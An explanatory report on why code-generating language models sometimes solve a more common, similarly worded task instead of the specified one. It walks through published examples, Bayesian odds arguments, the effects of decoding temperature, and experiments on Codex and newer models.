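# How frequent patterns in training data make code-generating models misread instructions

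## What the error is and how it was first described

A code-generating model is a language model that writes program code from a description in words, existing code, or both. Sometimes the program runs without errors but solves the wrong task, one that is worded similarly to the requested task and is more common in the model's training data. Google researchers described this pattern in 2021, using short Python exercises. Distinguishing it from an ordinary bug requires knowing something about how developers train these models and how researchers grade the output.

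### Training, prompts and tests

Developers first train the model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text and code. They split the corpus into tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model what usually comes next, but it does not include running programs to check that they work. Most current models then go through post-training, so that they follow instructions where a model with only pretraining might just continue the text. In this stage, developers train the model further on example requests with suitable answers, or reward it for good outputs.

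The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts writing. The specification is everything in the prompt that defines what the program must do: the description, the function's name and inputs, any example results, and any rule that departs from convention. The model writes the program one token at a time, using a procedure called decoding to choose each token based on the probabilities the model assigns. If decoding involves chance, the same prompt can produce a different program on each run, and researchers call each of these programs a sample.

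To score a sample, researchers run it. A test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must return, and a sample counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Two collections of Python problems recur in this literature: HumanEval, with 164 problems, and Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), with 974. The usual score is pass@k, which *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of pretraining, defines as the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. If each sample passes independently with probability p, then

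pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample has a 1/80 chance of being correct, pass@80 is about 63%, so a model can get credit for a problem it gets wrong nearly every time.

Pretraining also does not directly improve what the tests measure. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) points out that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, while correctness depends on what the finished program does. The paper shows two programs that the model CodeLlama generated for the same task. One compares all pairs of elements in a list and passes, while the other compares only neighbours and fails. The model's average confidence in the tokens was about the same for both.

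### Problems with a more common sibling

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) gave the 2021 description and introduced MBPP, a set of programming problems. Crowdworkers wrote each problem as a short description, a reference solution and three tests. The largest model tested had 137 billion parameters. Its pretraining corpus held 2.81 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, of which 18.7 billion (about 0.7%) came from pages that mixed code with text, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites. The model had no modern post-training, and the researchers steered it by placing a few solved problems in the prompt before the new one. They then drew 80 samples per problem. With three solved problems in the prompt, at least one sample was right on 58.4% of the problems, but only 16.77% of all samples were right.

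For the 137-billion-parameter model, over 63% of failing samples ran but returned a wrong result. The researchers read through problems on which most samples had failed and found one group in which each problem had what they called a more common sibling with similar keywords.

Their main example gives a list of digits and asks for "the largest number that can be formed" from them. The model wrote a program that finds the largest digit in the list. Reduced to essentials, the specified reading (the task that the specification describes) and the common reading (the similar task that turns up more often) look like this:

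```python
# Specified reading: join the digits into the largest number
def find_max(digits):
    ordered = sorted(digits, reverse=True)
    return int("".join(str(d) for d in ordered))

# Common reading: pick the largest element
def find_max(digits):
    return max(digits)
```

Given the input [1, 2, 3], code that follows the specified reading sorts the digits into 3, 2, 1, joins them and returns 321, while code that follows the common reading returns 3. Both return 7 for a one-digit list such as [7], so a test on that input would miss the error.

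Austin and colleagues put all three tests into the prompt along with the sentence, so the model also had sample results that rule out the common reading. These seem to have had little effect, since across the benchmark the model solved only three more problems when shown three tests instead of one.

The same error appeared four years later in a much smaller model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the digits task to two versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The instruction-trained version sorted the digits and passed, while the version with only pretraining tried to use "max" and failed. The researchers could also make the instruction-trained version fail by suppressing an internal signal tied to the word "sort". It then wrote a loop that keeps the largest digit, directly below its own comment correctly restating the task.

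Austin and colleagues give two further cases. In one problem, the task was to find a "maximum difference", but the model computed a maximum. For the list [4, 9, 6], the largest difference between two elements is 5, while the maximum is 9. In another, the task was to write a function that reverses only the vowels of a string, but the model collected the vowels. For "hello", the right answer is "holle", while a program that collects vowels returns "eo". The researchers suggested the name "linguistic off-by-one" errors for such failures, in which a small change in wording makes a large change in meaning. The name comes from the programmer's term for a loop that runs one step too many or too few.

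The digits case is the clearest of the three because the short program is a complete and very familiar solution to a different problem. The other two programs could be unfinished attempts at the requested task, since a program must find the vowels before reversing them and may need a maximum to compute a maximum difference. Austin and colleagues report unfinished solutions as a separate kind of failure. When asked for the longest palindromic subsequence of a string, the model recorded the positions of mirrored letters and got no further.

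Austin and colleagues also inferred the explanation. They remarked that the internet is full of exercises on finding the largest number in a list, which made the behaviour "perhaps not surprising", and suggested that the model may latch onto keywords from such exercises. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, objected that the output doesn't show where the error arises, because the same wrong program could result from failing to extract the right task from the English sentence or from extracting it and then making a mistake in the code.

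The 2021 model and its scores have long been surpassed. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models scored 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP by mid-2026. The error has persisted on harder problems under other names. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) calls it "wrong problem mapping". *TGPR* (2025), a paper on automatic debugging, has a broader category for code that addresses a tangentially related problem, whether or not that problem is common.

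### Ambiguity, inability and default choices

A misreading here means output that fits a different reading of the specification, even though the specification is clear. Three other situations can produce the same wrong program.

The specification may be ambiguous. MBPP at first contained requests such as counting the squares in a rectangle, which a person could take in several ways. Austin and colleagues edited part of the collection by hand to remove such ambiguities. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the 137-billion-parameter model solved 63% before the edits and 79% after, so a good share of its apparent errors had come from the questions. It therefore matters that they took their sibling examples from the hand-checked problems. Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues found tests that required particular column names in an output file, although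 the prompt gave none.

The task may be too hard for the model. Austin and colleagues list specialised mathematics problems, such as writing a function for Eulerian numbers, among those with the worst results. If a model cannot write that function however the instruction is worded, we learn little about how it handled the instruction when it writes a familiar formula instead.

The specification may also leave the point open, so the model has to choose. This default choice is a preference, not an error. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. One program keeps the remaining values in order of first appearance, another returns them sorted, and both do what was requested.

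Their experiment is useful because it measures these things separately on the same tasks. Liang and colleagues wrote 20 families of short descriptions, each compatible with two rules, A and B, and built 120 pairs of prompts from them. They ran each description alone, then with the rule spelled out in words, then with three tests whose expected outputs fit only one of the rules. The model Qwen3.8-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, gave these results:

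| What the prompt contained | Programs that followed rule A | Programs that followed rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 81.4% | 14.7% |
| Rule A or rule B stated in words | 100% (A stated) | 100% (B stated) |
| Tests that fit only rule A or only rule B | 95.6% (A tests) | 70.3% (B tests) |

The top row shows a strong default choice. The middle row rules out an inability to follow rule B as the cause. In the bottom row, the tests make clear which rule is required, yet almost 30% of the programs that should have followed rule B did not. Some of these may have followed neither rule. For an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Liang and colleagues report specifically how many programs followed rule A when the tests required rule B, and the figure was 65.0%.

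Inability is harder to distinguish from misreading than it appears from the table. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B followed rule B only 43.3% of the time even when the prompt stated the rule in words, and Liang and colleagues take this as a limit on what the model can implement. But many of their rules are simple, such as returning the last position of a maximum instead of the first. Some of the failing programs may have followed rule A even though the prompt stated rule B, which would make them misreadings.

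### Four conditions for a frequency-driven misreading

To say that training frequency caused a misreading is a stronger claim than to say that a misreading occurred. It needs four things to hold:

1. The specification is explicit about the task.
2. The output solves another task.
3. That other task is more common in the training data.
4. The model can do the specified task when the familiar cue is removed.

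The instruction must be explicit, which rules out ambiguous requests and choices the model makes by default. The code must also solve a different task, which rules out ordinary bugs and half-finished programs. Checking that the model is able to do the requested task takes a second prompt that asks for the same thing without the words associated with the common task. For the digits problem, this prompt could ask the model to arrange the digits in descending order and read them as a single integer, without mentioning a "largest number".

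The condition on training data is needed because a model can attempt the wrong task for other reasons. Austin and colleagues noticed that failed programs often referred to a data structure from one of the solved problems in the prompt. Such an error comes from the prompt and is not evidence of what was frequent in training.

Most studies establish only some of the four. In the original digits case, the instruction was explicit, since the researchers had checked the problem by hand and the prompt included its tests, and the program plainly solves a different task. The study does not establish the rest. Austin and colleagues searched their pretraining corpus to see whether the model could have memorised the solutions, and found that 32 of the 974 problems had more than half of their lines somewhere in the corpus. They did not count how often the task of finding the largest element of a list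 appears there compared with the task of forming the largest number from a list's digits. They also do not report a version of the digits problem without the familiar phrase. The success of the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B shows that a small model can do the task, but this is only suggestive, because it is a different model with different training.

A later example has a different weakness, unclear wording. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that imitates a famous exercise from the practice site LeetCode. The original asks for the single median of two sorted arrays taken together. The imitation asks for "the medians of the two arrays" and does not say that the arrays are sorted. All five models tested, among them Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, returned code for the original. They could surely find the median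 of one array, though the researchers did not test that separately. But the problem's sentence about running time breaks off before it gives a limit. A person who knew the original could easily take "medians" for a copying mistake too, and might well have answered as the models did.

Liang and colleagues come closest for Qwen3.8-27B, because they use explicit tests and show that the model can apply both rules. They did not count how often rule A and rule B occur in the training data, so their results show that the model's preference persists despite contrary evidence in the prompt, but not where that preference comes from.

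## How training frequency becomes a preferred reading

Training frequency is an obvious possible source of the preference that Liang and colleagues measured. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to argue that any system that learns to predict text well will lean towards outputs that are frequent overall. They claim only that a language model's behaviour should resemble the result of this calculation, not that the model carries it out internally.

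### The odds of the common reading

Their argument extends to two readings of a programming task. What follows is an analysis with assumed numbers, not a measurement of any model.

Let C be the common reading, S the specified reading and x the prompt. Bayes' rule gives P(C | x) = P(C) × P(x | C) / P(x), and the same holds with S in place of C. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(x):

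P(C | x) / P(S | x) = [P(C) / P(S)] × [P(x | C) / P(x | S)]

The left side is the odds of the common reading over the specified one, given the prompt. On the right, the first ratio is the prior odds, which compare how often the two tasks occur in the training data. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often people with each task in mind write these particular words.

In the digits problem, suppose the training data contains 5,000 exercises on finding the largest element of a list and 100 on forming the largest number from a list of digits. The prior odds are then 50 to 1 for the common reading. Suppose also a phrase like "the largest number that can be formed" appears in 1% of the common exercises and 10% of the rare ones, so the wording favours the specified reading 10 to 1. Multiplying 50 by 1/10 gives odds of 5 to 1 for the common reading, a probability of 83%. Counting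 exercises gives the same answer, because the phrase appears in 50 common exercises and 10 rare ones.

People write loosely, so some use that phrase for the common task, and the likelihood ratio reflects this. If the phrase appeared in 5% of the common exercises, it would be weaker evidence for the specified reading, and the odds would be 25 to 1 in favour of the common one. If it appeared in only 0.1% of them, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of the specified reading. With prior odds of 50 to 1, the specified reading is more probable only when the wording is more than 50 times as likely under it as under the common reading.

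Tests in the prompt barely helped the model that Austin and colleagues studied, even though a test should rule out the common reading. If a test expects 321 from [1, 2, 3], code that returns the largest element fails it, so P(x | C) should be close to zero, too low for any realistic prior odds to offset. One explanation, from McCoy and colleagues, is that models estimate likelihoods imperfectly. If a model gives some likelihood to an answer that the prompt rules out, that answer's frequency in the training data can still lead the model to choose it.

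One test of the effect of frequency used rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so each message has exactly one correct decoding. The 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also decoded rot-13 much better than a shift of two places, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer in Internet text. This is good evidence that frequency affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that it causes misreading, since a model can fail at a rare task without doing the common one instead.

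### Sensible on ordinary text, wrong under an instruction

A model that has to continue a random exercise from the imagined data should favour the common reading, because five out of six exercises with the phrase go on to find the largest element. A predictor that used only the wording would give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the specified reading and would usually be wrong.

Users who spell out an unusual rule in an instruction generally mean it, and they intend to run the code. Among these users, the rare task is more common than in the corpus and loose wording is less common, so both ratios should move towards the specified reading. A model that keeps the corpus values correctly predicts what usually follows such text but still gets the request wrong. McCoy and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch to the human appetite for fatty food, which was useful when food was scarce and can be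 harmful when it is plentiful.

Post-training could correct the mismatch by teaching the model to give instructions more weight, or it could make the mismatch worse. In many post-training methods, human annotators compare answers and developers reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they blame for models' loss of variety after post-training. Their finding concerns variety, but if annotators also prefer familiar-looking code, the same bias would make the model more likely to choose the common reading of an instruction.

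### What decoding adds

How often the common program appears depends on decoding, so a probability of 83% doesn't mean it appears 83% of the time. Suppose a single token decides between the readings. In the digits problem, "return" might begin the short program that finds the largest element, while "ordered" begins the one that sorts the digits.

The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the likeliest token. Here it would produce the common reading every time. Other methods draw the token at random and use a setting called temperature, written τ, to control how random the draw is. The procedure raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The odds between two tokens therefore also rise to the power 1/τ. As *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's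 probabilities unchanged, and temperatures close to 0 approach greedy decoding. For the worked example:

| Decoding | Odds for the common reading | Share of programs with the common reading |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 3,125 to 1 | 99.97% |
| Greedy | not applicable | 100% |

Drawing several samples helps much less at low temperature. If every program that starts on the specified reading is correct, ten samples include at least one correct program 84% of the time at temperature 1, 32% of the time at temperature 0.5, and never with greedy decoding.

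Low temperature raises the probability of whichever reading is already more likely, even if it is the less common one in the training data. If the wording favoured the specified reading 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, that reading would lead 2 to 1 and greedy decoding would produce it every time. A small change in wording can therefore correct a consistent misreading.

The figures in the table hold only if a single token decides between the readings. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is different from sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs. Suppose the common reading of the digits problem can begin in two equally likely ways, with a call to "max" or with a loop. Each opening is then only 2.5 times as likely as the specified reading's single opening. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 6.25 to 1 for each opening and 12.5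 to 1 for the two together, half the figure in the table. With six equally likely openings, each would have a probability of 14%, against 17% for the specified reading's opening. Greedy decoding would then choose the specified reading, even though the common one has 83% of the probability.

According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), post-training leaves current models with next-token probabilities so concentrated that repeated samples hardly vary. Sampling at temperature 1 may therefore behave much like greedy decoding. Users also cannot always change the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

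### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

So far this report has treated the prompt as a single piece of evidence, but prompts often contain several examples. Models can learn a task from these examples without further training, an ability known as in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation of this ability, which later work on misreading builds on.

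They imagine that each training document has a hidden concept that shapes the text. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it then averages over the possible concepts (the paper writes an integral where a sum appears here):

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

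The last term is the probability of a concept given the prompt, which the odds calculation above works out for two readings. Xie and colleagues proved that as the number of examples grows, the model's most likely output becomes the correct one, provided that the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from all the others and the prior gives that concept some probability. Roughly, each example multiplies the odds, so even a large prior advantage disappears quickly. In the worked example, the common reading starts ahead 5 to 1. If each additional example favoured the specified reading 10 to 1, it would lead 2 to 1 after one example and 20 to 1 after two.

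The proof applies to artificial documents and to a model that has learned their distribution perfectly. Experiments on real models support it in part. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, but often from skewed starting points. The flips also influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. In the code experiment by Liang and colleagues, however, Qwen3.8-27B followed a rule stated in words more reliably than one shown through tests. It would therefore be unwise to assume that either examples or explicit statements always have more influence.

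Several examples may also provide less evidence than the simple multiplication implies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence as growing more slowly than the number of examples. Users cannot simply tell the model to give the evidence more weight, either. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the balance between prior and evidence is learned in training and cannot be controlled directly.

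Strong evidence can still overcome a strong preference. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested models on problems with several valid solutions. The least popular solutions made up as little as 4 to 10% of the models' answers when they could choose freely. When added facts left only one solution valid, the models gave it 95 to 100% of the time. The study tested default choices, but it shows that a model can reach an answer it rarely gives unprompted, at least when the added facts are decisive.

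### The latent key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use these ideas to explain hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or contradicts the prompt. They argue that some hallucinations happen even though the model has the knowledge it needs, because it follows a frequent association instead of a rarer one that fits the prompt.

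Their theory has two hidden variables. A key is a salient feature of the prompt, such as a word or a pattern, that gives evidence about what to do. A task is what the model retrieves on the basis of that key. The model goes from the prompt z to a key k, then to a task t, and finally to an answer y. Its overall prediction adds up all the possible paths:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

The prior for a path comes from counts in the training data. The frequency of a key, π(k), is its share of all key occurrences. The frequency of a task given a key, π(t | k), is the task's share of all tasks that occur with that key. Multiplying the two frequencies gives π(k, t), the prior for the pair.

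Hu and colleagues then compare two paths, the correct one (k*, t*) and a shortcut (k_s, t_s), which by definition is the more frequent pair. They make three assumptions:

1. The two keys have nearly all the probability between them, and the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight.
2. The same is true of the two tasks, once the key is fixed.
3. Each path leads to its own answer and hardly ever to the other's, and the shortcut path is at least as confident in its answer as the correct path is.

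Under these assumptions, their dominance theorem states that

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

where y_s is the shortcut answer, y* is the correct answer and ≳ means "at least approximately". The more frequent path wins, even if the prompt contains evidence against it.

The theorem is less general than it looks. Its proof drops a factor that does not depend on the prompt, on the grounds that it is bounded, but even a bounded factor can reverse the result. Suppose that the two keys are equally frequent. The shortcut key occurs half the time with the shortcut task and half the time with the correct task, while the correct key occurs with the correct task 10% of the time and with unrelated tasks otherwise. The prior ratio then favors the shortcut 5 to 1. But assumption 2 removes the unrelated tasks, so the correct key always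 leads to the correct task, while the shortcut key still leads to the shortcut task only half the time. This favors the correct path 2 to 1. The theorem is most reliable when the shortcut is far more frequent than the correct path.

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, key selection bias, the model responds to the wrong feature of the prompt. In their example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The digits problem looks similar, with "largest number" as the familiar feature and "that can be formed" as the decisive one.

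In task retrieval bias, the model has the right key but retrieves the wrong relation. The example is a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because he is so strongly linked to relativity. The explanation given for this case also describes two competing keys, the familiar link and the rarer negation, so the two kinds of failure are not clearly distinct.

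### Tests of the model

The tests that Hu and colleagues ran are not coding tests. For the main one they took pairs of scientists with similar profiles, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that excluded one of them. Models from four families had to choose between the two names, without web search. Across 2,925 questions the error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%:

| Model | Error rate with little or no reasoning | Error rate with more reasoning |
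|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.50% | 3.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.

To test whether the models lacked the facts, the researchers asked about each scientist separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 76.34% of cases, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, the error rate was zero in six of the eight model settings and at most 3.38% in the other two. The models could compare facts they were given, but they had more trouble recalling the right fact and applying it while a competing association was present.

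A second test used 500 everyday questions like the car-wash one. Error rates ranged from 3.60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 36.40% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

None of this establishes that frequency caused the errors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure training frequencies, and their one indirect check went against the simplest version of the idea, in which models favour whoever appears most often. They scored each scientist's fame by the length, views and links of their Wikipedia page. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant associations are specific, such as the link between a person and an award.

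*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, and the most popular answer was the most frequent word in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. For code, this suggests that the prior odds should be estimated from how often a task follows similar descriptions, rather than from how often "max" appears in the corpus.

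### Does the prompt change the odds?

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two keys. In the odds calculation, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1. The digits example would then stay at its prior odds of 50 to 1, or 98% for the common reading, however clearly the user wrote the instruction. Because the theorem assumes that the instruction has no effect on the odds, it cannot explain why the instruction failed.

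Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a special case, which they expect to hold when the two keys rarely occurred together in training, so that the model never learned which one matters when both are present. If the keys often occurred together, the model may have learned to tell from the context which one is relevant, and can then avoid the error. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how often any of their keys occurred together. The explanation also overlooks that a model might work out an unfamiliar combination from what it knows about the parts.

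They also give a weaker version of the result in which the prompt affects the odds. If the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each path by at most a factor B, the shortcut's odds are at least its prior odds divided by B². With prior odds of 50 to 1, the shortcut is certain to remain more likely only if B is below about 7. This version is easier to believe, but applying it requires measuring the strength of the evidence in the prompt.

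Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured it for the car-wash question. They read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" from seven open models, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash. But compared with the coffee-shop question, the car-wash wording moved every model towards driving by a roughly constant 2.0 to 10.1 in log-odds. With natural logarithms, this multiplies the odds of driving by about 7 to 24,000.

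The prompt does change the odds, but not by enough. The pattern is close to what the odds calculation predicts, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. One term is a preference for walking that weakens with distance, and the other is a shift away from walking that comes from the car wash. In the six models that failed, the preference outweighed the shift until the distance reached between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Li and colleagues did not trace the preference to training frequency. The models also had to infer that the car must be at the car wash, so the failure is not a misreading of an explicit rule.

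They also found the opposite error, which a preference for the easy option would not explain. In 100 other scenarios, they removed the constraint with a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, so that the simpler action became the right one. Ten models, tested in July 2026, still chose the more demanding action in 12 to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original theory, restores the missing prior ratio. It writes the odds between two keys as their prior ratio multiplied by how strongly the question is associated with each, which is the same form as the odds calculation. It still assumes that the text around the question doesn't affect these odds. In tests on the scientist questions, associations between people and keywords were about as strong for correct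 answers as for wrong ones, so a strong association caused an error only if it outweighed the opposing evidence. Models' preferences also shifted towards facts that appeared more often in further training.

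## Solving a more common problem than the one described

A familiar association led models to a wrong name in the scientist questions, and in code generation it can lead them to write a whole program for the wrong task. Many short exercises have one standard solution, which tutorials and practice sites repeat with small variations. When a new task shares most of its words with such an exercise, the shared words make the model more likely to write the standard solution, and the few words that differ must have a stronger effect to prevent this.

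### From keywords to a familiar program

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) looked for prompt words neglected by CodeGen-2.7B, a small Salesforce model. It used the model's attention, which is the weight given to each earlier token when computing the next one. One task was to raise the individual elements of a list to the n-th power, but the model's program raised only the element at position n. For the list [2, 3, 4] and n = 2, it returns 9 instead of [4, 9, 16]. None of the most attended words came from the phrase about individual elements. Another task was to count the positions at which two lists have equal elements. The model instead wrote a check of whether the two inputs were equal, and "count" was not among the most attended words.

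The study groups 13 wrong programs with the first example and 6 with the second. Attention weights are only weak evidence of what caused an output. Both example programs are also simpler than the ones requested, so a preference for simple code would explain them just as well as familiarity does.

Stronger models make similar errors on harder problems. *MAS-Algorithm* (2026), a paper on solving contest problems with several cooperating models, lists recurring failures without giving rates. Some programs tested whether a whole string is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) when the question was whether it contains one. For example, "xabba" contains "abba" but is not itself a palindrome. Other programs treated the task as an unrelated classic problem, so the whole solution was built on the wrong structure.

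Familiar wording can also help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined cases in which rewording the prompt turned a wrong program into a right one. In 14 of them (27%), the change replaced a specific noun with a more general one, such as "boxes" with "containers". The researchers think the new word triggered a standard algorithm, which in these cases was the right one. In other cases, they think new variable names stopped the model from retrieving a wrong solution it had memorised. Both explanations are inferred from the output, but they fit the idea that a single word can determine which program the model writes.

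### Subsequence or substring

A substring is an unbroken stretch of a string. A subsequence keeps the order of the characters but may skip some. The two words look alike and occur in similar exercises, and the code for them differs. The following is a constructed illustration, not the output of a model:

```python
# Specified reading: is t a subsequence of s?
def contains(s, t):
    remaining = iter(s)
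    return all(ch in remaining for ch in t)

# Possible common reading: is t a substring of s?
def contains(s, t):
    return t in s
```

For s = "abcde" and t = "ace", the subsequence function returns True and the substring function returns False. With t = "bcd", both return True, so testing with that input would not reveal the error.

Nobody seems to have measured how often models confuse subsequences with substrings. But people who write programming problems evidently expect readers to confuse them, because they often qualify the word "subsequence". A contest problem reproduced in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) requires one string to be a subsequence of another and adds "not necessarily continuous" in brackets. Another, quoted in *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2026), uses "consecutive subsequence" for what programmers normally call a substring.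 If training text uses "subsequence" in both ways, the word is weaker evidence for the textbook meaning than a careful user would assume, and the likelihood ratio in the odds calculation is closer to 1.

### Sum of squares or square of a sum

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tested OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, with experiments modelled on psychology research into human judgement. One experiment drew on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. By analogy, they expected Codex to answer some prompts with the solution to a related task that appeared more often in its training data.

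Jones and Steinhardt combined three operations on two numbers (sum, difference and product) with four operations on one number (square, cube, quadruple and square root), which gives 12 combinations. Each can run in two orders. For example, a function can square its inputs and then add them, or add them and then square the result. Programmers compute sums of squares for distances and variances, so Jones and Steinhardt conjectured that the order with the single-number operation first is more common on GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied much of Codex's training data.

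Codex solved 50% of the tasks in the order assumed to be more common and 17% in the reverse order. Where reversing the order led to an error, 75% of the outputs were the solution for the common order. In one example, the task was to square the sum of two inputs. Codex named the function `square_sum` but returned `x ** 2 + y ** 2`, which gives 5 instead of 9 for the inputs 1 and 2. The two formulas agree whenever one input is 0, so a test must use two non-zero numbers to detect the error.

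The design has two strengths. Both orders use the same two operations, so neither should be much harder than the other, and Jones and Steinhardt checked what the wrong programs computed instead of only counting failures. The result also held when they rewrote the prompts from commands into definitions, in the style of comments on GitHub. But the samples are small. If there was one prompt for each combination and order, the accuracies correspond to 6 and 2 correct programs out of 12, and the 75% is probably three programs out of four. Jones and Steinhardt also did not count how often each order occurs in the training data.

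Such tasks also need careful wording. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of unclear requirements, includes the instruction "Output the square of A + B". This could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, and a model that picks either has made a default choice. The instruction to square the sum of the inputs does not have this ambiguity.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports another confusion about what to square. The program must take every contiguous part of a list, count its distinct elements, square each count and add up the squares. Six of ten sampled programs were right, but the other four squared the number of times each element occurs. The part [1, 2, 1] has two distinct elements, so it should contribute 4. The wrong programs compute 4 + 1 = 5, because 1 occurs twice and 2 occurs once. The specification included a worked example, so this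 is a good candidate for a misreading, but it is unclear whether squaring frequencies is the more common task.

### The other Codex experiments of 2022

Jones and Steinhardt ran four further tests on Codex, which show that many wrong programs have a source other than a common task in the training data. In one, they placed an irrelevant, unfinished function before each HumanEval problem. Its body was a single line, such as a command to print "Hello world!". Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and on average it copied the line into 81% of its outputs. In another, the added function was a faulty attempt at the problem itself. When the prompt also contained at least one line of the correct solution, Codex reused the faulty function's loop in 32 to 61% of its programs.

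The prompt directly caused these errors, as when the model that Austin and colleagues tested borrowed data structures from solved examples, but training may also have contributed. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that on GitHub, a file with one unfinished function may often continue with another, so copying the line could be a good prediction of the text even though it doesn't give the user what they asked for.

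The third test gave functions misleading names. Codex could write all 90 simple arithmetic functions when the prompt did not request a name. When the prompt requested a name that contradicted the task, such as `product_plus_2` for a function that adds its inputs, accuracy fell to under 5%. Between 52% and 80% of the programs did what the name suggested, depending on where the name appeared.

The last test asked Codex to take a harmful action, deleting all files that import every package on a list. With one or two packages, Codex wrote correct code for 90% of the prompts. With three or more, it wrote code that deleted the wrong files for at least 80% of the prompts. This code typically deleted any file that imports at least one of the packages, or checked only for the first package. Jones and Steinhardt say the full condition is difficult, so the model substitutes an easier one. The resulting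 program performs a different task, but their explanation does not depend on training frequency.

### Ascending or descending order

Reversing a sort usually takes one extra argument, so a model that can sort in ascending order should also be able to sort in descending order. Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues used this in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (2023) to test whether Codex followed a description or retrieved the solution to the nearest familiar problem. They inverted the specifications of three beginners' problems from Aizu Online Judge, a practice site. They then generated 20 programs for each inverted problem with a later version of Codex and read them.

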